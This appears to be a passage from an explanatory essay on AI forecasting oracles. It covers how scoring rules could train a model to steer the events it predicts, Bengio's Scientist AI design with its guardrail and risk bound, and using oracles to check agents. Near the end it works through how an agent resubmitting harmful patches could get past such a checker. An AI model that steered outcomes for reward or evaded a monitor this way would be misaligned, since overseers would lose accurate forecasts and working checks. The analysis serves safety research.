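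Dividing payments by their standard deviation can greatly distort a forecast. Suppose the true chance of an on-time launch is 70% and the model's sampled forecasts are all close to 70%. Under the quadratic rule, raising the forecast by one point gains about $12 if the launch is on time and loses about $28 if it is late. Over 100 launches, the gains and losses both come to about $840, so the forecast stays at 70%. But the standard deviation of the payments is larger after a late launch by the same ratio of 28 to 12, so dividing by it makes the upward and downward adjustments equally strong. With 70 adjustments up and 30 down, the forecast climbs towards 100%. The linear score, which pays in proportion to the probability given to the actual outcome, has the same flaw.

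Subtracting the average, however, can reduce the incentive to influence the outcome. If the developer scores all the sampled forecasts against one recorded outcome, each forecast's reward is its own score minus the group's average. Apart from a constant factor, this is Hudson's zero-sum score, with the other samples in place of rival forecasters. When the samples nearly agree, a more predictable outcome raises all their scores by nearly the same amount, so training barely rewards influencing the outcome.

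*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) describes a forecasting agent that keeps learning as events resolve. Its environment generates questions about the future and makes them harder as the agent improves. The agent earns a reward if the outcome it considered most likely happens. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, so a forecast of 60% earns the same reward as one of 90%.

This kind of continual training would create a risk if people acted on the forecasts before the events resolved, because the agent would then learn partly from outcomes it had influenced. The gains in *AlphaBet* are evidence that scoring rules can teach a language model to forecast better, but they don't show whether a model would learn to steer events if its published forecasts determined its reward.

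### Scientist AI

The most developed proposal for an AI predictor without a stake in what it predicts is Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In the original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the system has no lasting goals and only calculates probabilities.

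The target of the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a set of starting assumptions and a fixed collection of data. Those probabilities don't depend on whether anyone would like the consequences of publishing them.

The main rule is that training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that the scoring, the updates and the choice between saved versions must not depend on what happens after people use the model's answers. The model can still predict those effects, for example by estimating that publishing a forecast of 90% would cause a bank run, but it gets no reward for causing one. Because the rule forbids choosing between versions by their record in use, it also rules out the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues tested.

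The developers would also rewrite most of the training data as records of what somebody said, because models that learn by imitating human text may pick up human goals, such as self-preservation. A manager's message would become "the manager wrote on 3 May that the launch was on schedule". The model would then have to work out separately, from all the evidence, whether the launch was on schedule.

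The choice between fixed points moves from training to an ordinary program that people can inspect. The program queries the model about what would happen if it published each possible figure. In the bank-run example, it would find that 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, and a written rule could have it publish 10%. If no figure is self-consistent, it can publish the one with the smallest error. The model needs training on such questions, so Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, harmless situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

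Another check, called a guardrail, uses the model to estimate the probability that releasing an answer would cause serious harm. If that probability is too high, the system gives no answer.

Could training produce a dangerous predictor anyway? Bengio and colleagues consider harms that require many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly telling the guardrail that the steps of a harmful plan are safe. They prove, under stated assumptions, that the chance of ending up with such a predictor is at most

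C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that the trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

Nobody has measured either number for a real system. Accurate predictors are rare among random networks, yet training finds them, so the rarity of dangerous predictors among random networks doesn't show that training will avoid them. The theorem therefore compares predictors with equal loss. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because training doesn't reward predictors for being dangerous. A critic could accept the theorem and still doubt this, since a feature that training favours for some other reason might be more common in dangerous predictors.

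### What removing the stake would cost

The proposal avoids random decisions and erased answers, but it needs a new way of preparing data. Bengio and colleagues specify what rewriting sources must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm. Their design also doesn't start from an existing language model, so LawZero would have to train its predictor from scratch. They suggest a cheaper experiment that adapts an existing model. It could show whether the approach improves safety and reasoning, but it wouldn't implement the full design.

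Answers may also take more computation. For a hard question, a second component generates possible explanations, the model estimates how likely each one is, and the system averages over many sets of explanations. The principal also gets fewer answers, because the system withholds them when it predicts too much harm and may abstain when it is too uncertain.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the rewritten data lose no information, so in principle a predictor with the same architecture, data and computing power could do anything a standard language model can. Their formal claims about accuracy concern what happens as data and computation grow without limit, and they haven't tested those claims on a working system. Their approach also relies on the model learning what a plain statement of fact means in areas where nearly all the evidence is hearsay.

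The principal can include recent news in the question, which reduces the handicap of a fixed dataset. But the model can't learn from its latest mistakes until the next training run. The developers may then add the outcomes to the data as ordinary observations, including outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced. The same kind of retraining led one newspaper to 10% and the other to 90%.

Consequence-invariance also constrains only the developer. If customers choose between rival predictors by their past scores, they are selecting on the consequences of the predictions, and the company that survives may be the one whose model happens to influence events most.

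### Competition from agents

Even if developers can afford to build an oracle, they may prefer to build an agent, an AI system that acts to achieve a goal. An agent can fix a software fault within seconds, while an oracle's user has to read a forecast, decide what to do and then do it. An agent can also run an experiment to answer a question that its existing data can't answer. A company that used only oracles could therefore fall behind one that used agents.

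Recent forecasting systems give this argument some support. The models in *AlphaBet* and *Evolving with Open Worlds* are agents that search for evidence, and part of *AlphaBet*'s improvement came from searching better. A pure oracle would have only the evidence people gave it.

Users can also turn an oracle into something close to an agent. A program can ask the oracle which of several actions is most likely to succeed, carry out that action, and ask again. Bengio and colleagues allow for this, and would put the goal in a program that people can inspect and have the predictor check each step. They acknowledge that the combined system may be an agent even though the predictor is not, and their safety results don't cover the combined system.

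The usual reply is that an oracle only has to be good enough for particular jobs, such as checking agents, and doesn't have to beat agents at everything. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes LawZero's system as built to watch, judge and block the models that companies already run. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes a software patch. The predictor estimates what the patch would do, and other, partly independent controls back up its judgment.

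A checker can be useful without being very accurate. Suppose agents propose 10,000 patches a month, of which ten are harmful. If the checker flags 90% of the harmful patches and 1% of the harmless ones, people review about 109 patches instead of 10,000 and still see nine of the ten harmful ones.

The same checker would do much worse against an agent trying to get a harmful patch through. If each new version had an independent 10% chance of getting past the checker, an agent that could submit 20 versions would succeed 88% of the time. The company would have to stop the agent after the first flag or two. A much more capable agent might also find a kind of harm that the checker never detects.

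Checking also brings back a problem from decision markets. If the company blocks every patch that the checker calls dangerous, it never learns which of them were safe. It could test some in an isolated copy of its systems, where a bad patch does no damage, but the results would be less reliable the more the copy differed from the real systems.

Policy advice is another job for which speed matters less. A government that takes six months to draft a law can wait a day for a forecast of what each version would do. It can also use a less capable oracle, as long as the forecasts are better than those its own advisers could produce. But its decision may affect millions of people, and most of the oracle's conditional forecasts will never be scored because the government will usually try only one version of the law.
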